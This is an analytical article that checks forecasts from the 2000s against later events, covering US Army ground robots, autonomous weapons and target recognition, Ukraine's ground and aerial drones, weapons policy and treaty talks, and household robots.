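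The auditors' doubts were well founded. By 2007 the estimate for the software had grown from 33.7 million lines of code to 63.8 million, and the GAO's cost estimate had risen by 79% to $163.7 billion. The Pentagon's independent estimates exceeded $200 billion. The crewed vehicles were supposed to weigh less than 20 tons so that a small transport plane could carry them, but they needed more armour and had grown to between 27 and 30 tons.

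Defense Secretary Robert Gates moved to cancel the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon ended the programme that summer. Gates objected mainly to the crewed vehicles, which he thought poorly suited to the roadside bombs and close fighting of Iraq and Afghanistan. The larger robots might therefore have lasted longer in a programme of their own, though they would probably still have been late. The Army kept working on the MULE for another two years before giving it up too.

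The backpack robot, the least autonomous machine in the plan, was a success. It survived because soldiers were already using it. By late 2007 they had 1,200 of an early version in Iraq and Afghanistan, and they had persuaded the developers to let them steer it with a controller like the Xbox's. The Pentagon counted about 8,000 ground robots of all types used in the two wars by 2010.

### The engineers' dates

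The Army had already received a more careful forecast. It had asked the National Research Council, which advises the U.S. government on science, whether unmanned ground vehicles would be ready for Future Combat Systems. The council's report, *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), found no basis for including highly autonomous vehicles in the first version of the programme, which the Army planned to have in service by 2010.

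The committee invented four example vehicles and estimated when the technology for each could reach readiness level 6, at which the parts have worked in a realistic environment. A complete, tested system is two levels higher, so soldiers would get such vehicles later than the estimated dates.

| Example | What it would do | Level 6 by fiscal year | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
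| Searcher | Explore buildings and tunnels under remote control | 2005 | Soldiers were using simpler robots for this in large numbers by 2007 |
| Donkey | Carry a small unit's supplies, following soldiers or going ahead | 2009 | Soldiers tried carriers that could follow them in Afghanistan in 2011–12 |
| Wingman | Carry out a mission beside crewed vehicles without step-by-step instructions | 2015 | No publicly known vehicle could do this in battle |
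| Hunter-Killer | Find and attack enemies as part of a networked team | 2025 | No publicly known team of ground vehicles could do this |

The Searcher arrived roughly on time, although the robots in Iraq couldn't do everything the committee wanted, such as making their own map of a building. The Donkey was two or three years late if the Afghan trial counts, a delay ratio of 1.3 to 1.4. The Wingman's ratio is already above 1.8. The Hunter-Killer is only just overdue, and because its forecast had a 23-year horizon, it would still count as a hit if it arrived by about 2032.

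The committee's forecasts held up better than the newspapers' did, but the committee also made its task easier. It called its dates "optimistic" and assumed that the Army would decide early what it wanted and solve every technical problem promptly. The Army did neither, so the schedule for the harder vehicles, which depended on those assumptions, went largely untested.

The committee's warnings have held up better than its predicted dates. It thought total autonomy was unlikely even between 2016 and 2025, and advised the Army not to aim for it. Clinton Kelly, an engineer who worked on the study, expected most of the Army's ground robots to need human control "for the foreseeable future". Both judgements were correct for more than twenty years. The committee also warned that developers had tested their vehicles in good weather, on known ground, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy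 present. These tests made the robots look much closer to being ready for war than they were.

Kelly underestimated how much money progress would take. In AFCEA's *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*, Kelly complained that funding peaked at about $5 million a year, and thought a dedicated group could make "astounding progress" with $10 million a year for five years. Companies later spent billions of dollars on driverless cars for paved roads, which are easier to navigate than a battlefield.

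### Why driving is harder than flying

Unmanned vehicles have a harder time navigating on the ground than in the air. An aircraft can follow satellite navigation from one point to another and, in most places, meet nothing on the way, while a ground vehicle has to keep deciding whether the next few metres are safe to drive over. The National Research Council noted that even rudimentary unmanned aircraft had taken more than 40 years to develop.

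Speed makes this much harder, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop and smaller obstacles can damage it. According to Kelly, a Humvee, the Army's standard light truck, can stop within about 8 metres at up to 10 miles per hour and needs to avoid only obstacles at least 30 centimetres across. At 40 miles per hour, it needs about 34 metres to stop, and a 10-centimetre object can be dangerous.

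The angle an object takes up in a camera's view shows how demanding this is. For a rock of height $a$ at distance $d$, and for a ditch of width $w$ seen across level ground by a sensor at height $h$, the angles in radians are approximately

$$\theta_{\text{rock}} = \frac{a}{d} \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{ditch}} = \frac{h\,w}{d\,(d+w)}$$

At the lower speed, the smallest dangerous rock spans just over 2 degrees of the view at the stopping distance. At 40 miles per hour, it spans about 0.17 degrees, a third of the full moon's width. The vehicle must also identify the rock in time to brake.

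Ditches are harder to detect from a distance than rocks, because doubling the distance halves the apparent size of a rock but cuts that of a ditch to about a quarter. From 34 metres away, a ditch one metre wide spans only about 0.07 degrees for a sensor 1.5 metres above the ground, and 0.03 degrees for one at 60 centimetres, which is already high for a small robot. This is why Kelly wanted sensors mounted at least five feet up, but a tall vehicle is easier for an enemy to see.

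A robot may detect an object without being able to identify it. Tall grass can hide a boulder, and a robot that cannot tell grass from rock will swerve around every clump. Popular Science's reporter watched one of the Army's experimental vehicles leave a dirt trail in Pennsylvania because it had computed a more direct route, which led into some trees. It braked, backed up, scanned both sides and eventually drove between two trunks. That was good performance for 2005, but a vehicle that stops in combat to work out its route is an easy target.

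Remote control avoids most of these problems because a person interprets the pictures. But it needs a reliable radio link, and hills and buildings block signals to ground vehicles far more often than to aircraft. It also still needs an operator, so it moves a soldier out of danger without reducing the number of soldiers needed. Kelly thought only vehicles that could drive themselves would allow the Army to have a much smaller force.

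### The one-third target

People changed the wording of Congress's 2000 goal as they repeated it. The National Research Council wrote that Congress had "mandated" that at least one in three future Army systems be unmanned, and Popular Science applied the fraction to all operational ground vehicles. Both versions would cover supply trucks, which the original goal did not.

In April 2015, Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, said the Army would fall well short of the target for unmanned ground vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. Robots had been useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

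The thousands of bomb-disposal robots did not bring the Army closer to the target, even though it had only a few times that many armoured vehicles. A 30-pound machine with a camera is not a combat vehicle in any ordinary sense, and Shyu did not claim that it was. To meet the target, the Army would need one unmanned combat vehicle for every two with crews. It owns thousands of crewed tanks, troop carriers and other fighting vehicles, so it would need thousands of unmanned ones.

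Fortune's *The U.S. Army Is Planning New, More Complex Battlefield Robots* (2018) reported that the Pentagon was about to spend almost $1 billion on ground robots over the next few years. Yet in August 2026 the Pentagon was still preparing a joint demonstration of such vehicles in North Dakota (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* listed several American programmes that had yet to turn "ambition into operational capability".

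The Army has almost certainly not met the old target, though nobody seems to publish an official count. *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October 2026 soldiers were trying out a prototype of the vehicle meant to replace the Bradley, the Army's main infantry fighting vehicle. The prototype has a crew, although the Army once called the project the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle.

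Treated as a forecast, the target had a horizon of 15 years, and 26 years have now passed:

$$\text{delay ratio} > \frac{2026 - 2000}{2015 - 2000} \approx 1.73$$

The 30% hit window closed in 2019. The ratio will grow by about 0.07 for every further year that the target remains unmet.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army was the first to use ground robots on a large scale outside bomb disposal. It did so because small flying drones carrying explosives have made the area near the front so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can no longer deliver supplies or collect the wounded there. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots.

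Ukrainian robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026. The monthly total had passed 25,000 by August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and it reached 31,398 in October. The vast majority of missions were simple supply runs, but robots also evacuated wounded soldiers, laid and cleared mines, launched drones and attacked Russian positions.

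These figures come from Ukraine's defence ministry, which gives units points for each successful mission they log and lets them exchange the points for equipment. Units therefore have a reason to record every trip, and perhaps to split one trip into two. Some of the fourfold increase may come from better record-keeping. But the rise is large, and this many brigades are unlikely to have set up robot units for machines they seldom used.

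Russia also uses ground robots, though the numbers are less clear. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives a separate tally by Ukraine's General Staff, which had recorded only 3,213 since 2022. The two counts must use different rules, since losses in one year cannot exceed losses in the whole war. Perhaps one includes damaged robots and the other only those destroyed. Either figure implies that Russia has sent thousands to the front.

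Attacks by robots alone are much rarer than supply runs. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported an assault near Kharkiv that used only ground robots and aerial drones. In autumn 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described machines with automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reported that Russian drones stopped them.

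In 2003 Johnson argued that commanders would send robots on attacks too dangerous for infantry, and that enemies would hesitate to sacrifice soldiers to destroy machines. This was partly right about such a fight. Ukraine did accept the risk of losing all 28 robots, but the Russians had no need to sacrifice soldiers because they could destroy the robots with drones. Axe expected the defeat to matter little because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots.

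Operators control nearly all of these robots remotely. At the end of November 2026, a Khartiia regiment announced that a robot had driven itself almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* called it the first reported mission of its kind. If it was the first, operators had at least partly steered the robots on the tens of thousands of earlier missions. The claim comes from the regiment itself, and other units may have done something similar without announcing it.

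Before the trip, soldiers scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The robot then followed a planned path, using its cameras and sensors to look for obstacles. This avoids much of the difficulty that held back the American programmes. Kelly had said that perception matters less "in an environment where you know a lot", and that in unknown terrain a vehicle has only perception to rely on. A supply robot that uses the same track every night can manage with a map, provided that shelling hasn't changed the ground too much, but a robot advancing into enemy territory usually has no such map.

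The regiment wants this technology so that a robot can keep going when it loses its satellite connection and operators can spend their time watching for mines and drones. A person still supervises the journey. In the National Research Council's terms, the robot is an advanced Donkey, which the committee thought could be technically ready by 2009.

American planners had expected ground robots to spread once they could drive themselves. Ukraine instead began using simple remote-controlled ones in large numbers and is now adding autonomy. It could do this because its robots are cheap enough to lose. The Pentagon is beginning to follow, but many of its robots are more complicated than the ones Ukraine buys (Croxton 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

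## Did weapons that select their own targets arrive when expected?

Weapons that select their own targets were in service before the 2000s, but they could recognise only very distinctive targets, such as a radar transmitter or an incoming missile. American planners expected software to recognise military vehicles by 2010, which was about half right. One American officer expected that by 2025 the armed forces would no longer rely on people to identify targets, and there is no public sign that this has happened. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator, but the operator has usually already chosen the target.

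### Steering, recognising and deciding

The pilot of an armed drone steers it, works out what the camera shows and decides whether to attack. A machine can take over one of these jobs without the others, but people in the 2000s often forecast all three together as "autonomy".

Automated steering came before automated target selection. In the late 1980s DARPA's Condor, an unarmed aircraft, flew whole missions by itself from take-off to landing, and according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense its ground station had no stick or rudder controls. By 2005 the Global Hawk, also unarmed, could do the same.

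Recognising a target is much harder than deciding to attack it, because a tank looks different from every angle and its crew may have covered it with branches. The decision to attack can be mechanically trivial, as in a landmine, which contains no computer and explodes when someone steps on it. Engineers can therefore make a reasonable forecast of when software will recognise a tank, but when it may fire at one without human approval depends on commanders and governments.

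### Ten levels of autonomy

The directors of the American military's research laboratories had agreed on a ten-level scale of autonomy, which planners used in the 2005 roadmap. At level 1 a person guides the aircraft remotely. At levels 2 to 4 a single aircraft monitors its own condition, adapts to failures and weather, and then replans its route. Levels 5 to 10 describe groups. Aircraft coordinate at level 5, change their tactics together at level 6 and pursue tactical goals as a group at level 7. Control is distributed among them at level 8, they pursue strategic goals at level 9, and level 10 is "fully autonomous swarms".

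The planners drew the levels against a timeline from 1955 to 2025 and placed aircraft on it, but they didn't give each level a deadline. The Predator was at about level 2 and the Global Hawk nearly at level 3. J-UCAS, the combat jet programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2006, was supposed to demonstrate at least level 6. The research budget had firmer dates, with the Air Force's laboratory planning to bring distributed control of several aircraft to technology readiness level 6, a working demonstration in realistic conditions, by fiscal year 2012.

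J-UCAS came close to its goal before the cancellation. In a test in early 2005, two X-45As encountered a simulated missile site that was not in their plan. The aircraft determined which of them was better placed to attack it, and a human operator then authorised the simulated strike. This looks like a simple case of level 6, since it involved only two aircraft and one unplanned target.

If we take the end of the timeline as the deadline for level 10, that forecast missed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. The software usually linked three drones, one to look and two to drop bombs. The drones divided the work among themselves, but a person chose the target and ordered the strike. The technology is useful but falls far short of a fully autonomous swarm.

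None of the scale's ten levels mentions a weapon, so a swarm that only took photographs could reach level 10. The planners expected the J-UCAS jets to share out weapons among themselves, but they set a separate goal of "protected positive control" over weapons on unmanned aircraft. One practical worry was how to replace the master arm switch, which a pilot flips in the cockpit before firing. A drone needed another way to arm its weapons, and a reliable way to make them safe again if the radio link failed. The scale therefore measured autonomy in flying, and people who cited it as a measure of progress toward killer robots were misreading it.

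### When would software recognise a tank?

The Department of Defense's planners expected software that could automatically recognise "large numbers of military vehicles" to be available for fielding in 2005–10. Two years later, the department's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* forecast that visual recognition in natural conditions, including automatic target recognition, was "at least a decade away", which meant 2017 at the earliest.

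The forecasts in the two editions may refer to slightly different abilities. A missile can recognise vehicles by radar without being able to understand a picture. Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, could search an area with its own radar, pick out armoured vehicles and ignore radar returns that did not resemble them. Under the rule that any advanced country counts, the earlier forecast deserves about half credit, because Brimstone could recognise tanks in open country but not military vehicles in general.

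The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile could find its own target, and it was ready on time. But the rules for Afghanistan required a person to identify each target, so by 2008 the Royal Air Force had paid for a version with an added laser seeker, which let the crew direct the missile at a chosen vehicle.

The 2007 forecast that image recognition would take "at least a decade" was better. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and by the end of that year it was helping analysts in the Middle East. For ordinary photographs the forecast was slightly too cautious, since by 2015 the best programs made about as few errors as a careful person on a standard test. But "at least a decade" sets only a lower limit, so the forecast would also have been correct if recognition had taken fifty years.

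A good score on photographs can still mean poor results in war, because the result depends on how many of the objects in view are real targets. Suppose that software spots a share $r$ of military vehicles and wrongly flags a share $f$ of civilian ones. If a share $p$ of all the vehicles is military, the proportion of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Software that correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones has an $r$ of 0.95 and an $f$ of 0.05. In a district with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would flag about 10 military and 50 civilian vehicles, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. On a road at the front where nine in ten vehicles are military, more than 99% would be correct. The same program would be dangerous in a city but quite accurate near the front line in Ukraine, where few civilians still drive.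 This dependence on location is one reason to distrust any single date for the arrival of "target recognition".

### When would commanders let the machine decide?

The clearest dated forecast about the decision to attack came from an Air Force major at the Naval War College. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Guetlein (2005) expected a revolution in warfare "within the next two decades", including a cultural shift away from requiring a person to identify the target before an attack. Guetlein argued that autonomous weapons could cut the time needed to find, track and strike a target from hours to minutes and eventually seconds. The person approving each strike would become the "weakest link", and commanders would ultimately be forced to do without one.

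The forecast's deadline was February 2025. By then American forces had weapons that could act alone in self-defence, but they were not publicly known to let machines choose whom to attack in an offensive. Even in the Air Force's 2026 missile test, an operator ordered the attack. The forecast therefore missed its date, but the 30% rule allows a twenty-year forecast a margin of six years, so it could still count as a hit until early 2031. Guetlein was more accurate about the pressure towards autonomy than about the date. Speed and jamming have both pushed armies in that direction, mostly in Ukraine rather than in the American forces.

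Official planners were more careful. In its 2007 roadmap, the Department of Defense called arming unmanned systems "highly controversial" and recommended a "crawl-walk-run" approach. It wrote that the first armed systems might need a person in control, and that more autonomous use of weapons "may be considered" as confidence grew. The Predator was already armed and controlled by a person, and the Department gave no date for the more autonomous use.

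The boldest official forecast was the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), which looked ahead to 2047. It predicted that people would move from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", watching and able to step in. By 2047, machines would be able to observe, decide and act within millionths or billionths of a second, and AI would let them make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input". Commanders could set how much freedom a machine had for each type of mission and change it instantly during the mission.

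These are forecasts of capability. The planners did not predict when machines would have permission to kill. They said only that political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes. They also allowed for leaders refusing permission, and wanted to keep crewed aircraft able to reach strategic targets in case data links failed or leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes". Making the forecast conditional was sensible, but it makes the plan hard to fault, because if no machine has permission to kill in 2047, the planners can say that the condition was never met.

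The plan's last stage began only in 2025, so most of it can't be scored yet. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan as official policy less than five years into its 38-year schedule.

### Sharkey, Arkin, Sparrow and Singer

Four writers were prominent in the public debate about these weapons as it took shape between 2007 and 2009. They wrote mainly about whether such weapons should exist and how they would change war. Few of their claims included dates, and being wrong about timing would not make their ethical arguments wrong.

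Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, warned in the Guardian in 2007 that robots which decided for themselves when to kill were high on the American military agenda, and he called for international rules. The roadmaps show that he was right about the agenda, but he gave no date for when such robots would arrive. In 2008 he also warned that falling prices would put robot weapons within reach of terrorists. Islamic State was dropping bombs from small drones by 2016, but people flew them, so only part of what Sharkey feared had happened.

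Sharkey's main technical argument was that no machine could reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, and that none would be able to soon. This was right for many years and is still largely right about people. A machine can recognise a tank by its shape, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep, and a soldier who is surrendering must not be shot. Sharkey did not say how long "soon" was, so the claim cannot be scored properly.

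Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, accepted that armies would eventually deploy autonomous robots and proposed to make the robots obey the laws of war. He designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against a set of rules and block it if it broke one. A test scenario used a real case from 2006, in which American forces found Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery and held their fire. Arkin hypothesized, without giving a date, that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers because they have no fear or desire for revenge. No army is publicly known to use such a governor, so the hypothesis remains untested in war.

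Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible if a fully autonomous weapon committed a war crime, because the programmer did not choose the act, the commander could not predict it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. This is an ethical argument, so it can't be judged early or late. Sparrow also expected, without giving a date, that the pace of combat and the weakness of radio links would push armies to remove the human operator. He was right about the mechanism, since jamming in Ukraine has had this effect on the last part of a drone's flight.

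P. W. Singer came nearest to a dated forecast in *Wired for War* (2009), which repeated Project Alpha's forecast of autonomous robots by 2025. That forecast was half right at best. The book also described many actual machines, which are easier to check. In *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016), Holland Michel and Gettinger followed up on 30 of them after seven years and found 13 active or deployed, three still in development and 14 cancelled or inactive.

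The list is a fair test of whether Singer had picked lasting technology, but a weak test of autonomy. Nearly all the systems that lasted were machines for surveillance, transport or bomb disposal, or armed drones with a crew on the ground. Only one, C-RAM, was built to fire without an operator's direct action. The Army began developing this gun in 2004 to protect bases in Iraq by shooting at incoming rockets and mortar shells. By early 2016 it had made more than 300 intercepts.

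Singer, the best-known writer on robot war, said in an interview with Holland Michel and Gettinger that the biggest surprise had been how heavily the United States came to use drones for covert strikes. People chose the targets, so this change needed very little new autonomy.

### What counts as choosing a target?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The words "selects" and "activated" leave room for argument, because a person chooses something whether they launch a weapon at an area or click on one particular truck.

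| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Detects incoming shells and fires at them | Yes, for defence |
| Harpy, from Israel | The area to search and the kinds of radar to attack | Finds a transmitter and dives on it | Yes |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Not publicly known | May have attacked without a data link | Unclear |
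| Ukrainian drone with final guidance | The exact target | Steers the last stretch | No |
| Drone that searches with a camera | The area and type of target | Picks one and attacks it | Yes, if it works as described |

If the definition is taken literally, weapons that select their own targets already existed at the time of the 2000s forecasts. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a small drone, in the 1980s, and China was buying it in the 1990s. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into the transmitter without human approval. It doesn't need good judgement to do this, because an air-defence radar emits a signal that identifies it and few civilians own one.

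The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that can circle, dive and explode, drew far more attention. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government had used drones, including the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator. Many newspapers took this to be the first time a robot had hunted down people on its own.

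The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode during an attack, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer's chief executive said afterwards that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had a good reason to say so. The case shows that a weapon advertised as able to select its own targets reached a war in 2020, but not whether anyone used that ability.

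Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on the part of its mission being considered. Jeffrey Caton, in a 2015 survey for the Strategic Studies Institute of the U.S. Army War College, argued that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and its operator, and that it varies with the task. An aircraft may fly on autopilot while a person steers its camera by hand. On this view, a whole weapon can't simply be classed as autonomous or not, which complicates forecasting but matches how drones in Ukraine work.

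### Final guidance in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a video link, which tends to fail near the target. Jammers are often close to what they protect, and trees or hills can block the signal once the drone is flying low. With final guidance, the operator finds a target, marks it on the screen and locks on. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres, even if the signal is lost.

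Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Even if the true gain is half as big, it justifies adding a few hundred dollars of equipment to a drone that costs about as much. The Department of Defense had foreseen the motive in general terms in its 2007 roadmap, where it wrote that unmanned systems had to become less dependent on bandwidth.

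It is less certain how many drones have this function. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones, or roughly 0.5%. The number then grew quickly. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance computers by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That figure covers only one supplier's deliveries and doesn't measure how often operators used the function. It is also under 1% of the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Other suppliers would raise the share, but only a minority of drones had the function in 2025.

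In these attacks, a person still recognises the target and decides whether to attack it. If the operator locks on to the wrong truck, the drone will hit it. Nobody can call the drone off after the link fails, even if a soldier near the target tries to surrender, but the same was true of many guided missiles in the twentieth century.

There is less evidence for drones that select their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked some on a small scale without a human operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. Saker was selling its product, and the Ukrainian officers were describing an enemy weapon from captured parts. Both accounts are plausible, because the hardware is cheap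 and the software is no longer unusual, but neither includes a count of attacks.

Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, falls between human and machine target selection. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route to a target. Months earlier, people had chosen the bases, the route and the kind of aircraft to hit.

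As of late 2026, armies probably use many weapons that steer themselves in the final seconds of an attack, but let weapons choose their own targets only occasionally and mostly out of public view. No public count separates the two uses. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. Drones that can pick out a tank on an empty road seem to have arrived sooner than that, though machines that can apply the laws of war in a crowded town may still take at least that long.

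### Forecasts about the rules

Planners and critics of the 2000s agreed that rules would be needed early. In its 2009 plan, the U.S. Air Force wanted policy decisions "in the near term", which its charts used to mean fiscal years 2009–10, so that the technology would not develop without guidance. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, about two years after that period ended.

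The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. It does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described that way. Nor does it ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but senior officials have to review them before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attack, such as C-RAM, could skip that review.

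Caton's survey for the Strategic Studies Institute also lists what the directive leaves out, including mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. Caton thought the last exclusion odd, since a driverless supply truck that runs out of control can also kill people.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding the department's principles for AI and changing the review process but keeping the wording about human judgement. The 2007 roadmap predicted that rules for armed robots would follow existing doctrine for other weapons, and they broadly did. Guetlein had expected the culture to move further, which the policy allows but does not require.

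International rules have taken much longer. Sharkey began calling for them in 2007. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms, and the talks began in Geneva the next year. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of a binding treaty by 2026, which governments missed.

On 21 November 2026, in the target year, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draw up a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. It is still undecided whether the text will be binding, so a forecast of "international rules by 2028" could come true without changing what any army is allowed to do.

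## Did household robots and driverless cars arrive when expected?

Millions of homes had robots by the end of the 2000s, but nearly all were vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers or toys. Trade bodies forecast the number of sales to within about 30%, while forecasts of a general-purpose robot servant were badly wrong. General Motors expected to have driverless cars on the road around 2018, but its cars still needed an attentive driver then. Driverless taxis, which hardly featured in the forecasts of 2008, now carry passengers in 15 American cities.

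### A robot in every home

In *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared robotics to the computer industry of the 1970s and wrote that nobody could say "when—or even if" it would take off. He gave no date of his own but cited forecasts from others. South Korea's information ministry hoped for a robot in every home by 2013, and the Japanese Robot Association predicted an industry worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion.

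Gates correctly predicted specialised machines that looked nothing like people, but he also thought the home PC would do their heavy computing. Robots instead came to rely on their own chips, phones and distant servers. The South Koreans were closer on this point. United Press International's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) described a trial in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens, in which most of the processing would happen over the Internet and people would control half the robots by mobile phone. The robots would cost $1,000 to $2,000, and their jobs included cleaning, reading to children and identifying visitors.

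The target date for the South Korean goal varied. Oh Sang-rok, who managed the ministry's project, was personally aiming for 2010. Gates reported 2013, United Press International reported 2020, and Korea Information Society's *Korea's Growth Engines* (2008) repeated a range of 2015 to 2020. Japan's Mitsubishi Research Institute had also projected at least one robot per household by 2020, according to The Korea Herald (2003).

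South Korea missed all of these dates, and simple arithmetic could have ruled out the early ones. The country had 14.3 million households in 2000, according to IT World Canada, but manufacturers had sold only about 4.4 million household robots worldwide by the end of 2008. Even the 2020 goal would have required a large share of world production. South Korea had about 21 million households by then, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, forecast worldwide sales of about 30 million floor-cleaning robots for 2016–19 in *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019*.

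### Counting vacuum cleaners

The IFR and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published sales forecasts that are much easier to score. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) put total sales by the end of 2004 at 1.2 million household robots and just over 900,000 entertainment robots. IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) gave new totals of 4.4 million and 2.8 million. The increases approximate sales for the forecast period.

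| Type of robot | Forecast sales, 2005–08 | Actual sales, 2005–08 | Actual as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 4.5 million | About 3.2 million | 71% |
| Entertainment | 2.5 million | About 1.9 million | 76% |

The previous year's forecast was also too high. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) reported that about 610,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers were in use at the end of 2003, and that people could buy over 4 million more by 2007. By the end of 2008, a year later, they had bought only about 3.8 million.

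The next forecast was probably too low. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the IFR projected sales of 4.8 million household robots for 2009–12. Annual sales of robot vacuums grew about 21% a year, from 940,000 in 2008 to 3.6 million in 2015. If that growth was steady, people bought roughly 6 million robot vacuums in 2009–12.

Errors of this size are respectable for a new product, but the forecasters had an easy task because they were predicting only four years ahead, for machines already on sale. Forecasts of the market's value were much worse. The Korea Herald listed predictions that the service-robot market would grow from $400 million in 2003 to $20 billion (Japan Machinery Federation), $24.3 billion (IFR) or $70 billion (South Korea's commerce ministry) in 2010. The IFR later valued all professional service robots sold by the end of 2008 at $11.2 billion, and household robots were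 too cheap to make up the difference.

The $50 billion forecast for 2025 also looks several times too high. Robot vacuums, the largest category, brought in roughly $10 billion a year by the mid-2020s.

### Moravec's generations of robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most detailed forecasts of what household robots would be able to do. Moravec matched the computing power of robots to the brains of animals, and expected machines to progress from the level of a fish to that of a person in about fifty years. The important step was the "universal robot", a machine about the size of a person that could run programs for almost any simple chore. Moravec, in *Robots*, a set of slides from around 2000, gave these dates:

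| Machine | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner that maps the home, recharges and empties itself | 2010 | Neato sold a mapping vacuum in 2010; iRobot sold one that also emptied itself in 2018 |
| Utility robot with arms, for several tasks | 2015 | No mass-market product by then; Roborock sold a vacuum with a small arm in 2025 |
| Universal robot for most simple chores | 2020 | No such robot on sale by 2025 |
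| Robot as competent as a larger mammal | 2030 | Not yet due |

The vacuum cleaner has a delay ratio of about 1.8 if it had to do everything on the list. The forecast was still good, because Moravec described a specific product that millions of people later bought. He was too pessimistic about the price of scanning lasers, which were then about $5,000 each. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) expected that price to fall only slowly, but seven years later Neato put a scanning laser in a $400 vacuum.

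Moravec's forecast of a universal robot was a clear miss. In 2003 he wrote that it might exist "perhaps by 2020", a horizon of 17 years, so the hit window, which extends 30% of the horizon past the forecast date, closed in early 2025. He expected a second generation within about 30 years that could learn from experience, a third within about 40 that could rehearse tasks in its imagination, and a fourth within 50 that had human-like reasoning.

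Moravec did not always move his forecast dates later. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote in 2008 that universal robots would perhaps exist by 2010, and that a robot with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040. About eight years earlier, he had published nearly the same sentence about 2010 with a computing-power figure a quarter as large, so he seems to have updated the hardware and kept the date. Read literally, the 2008 forecast for universal robots had a delay ratio above 8 by the end of 2025.

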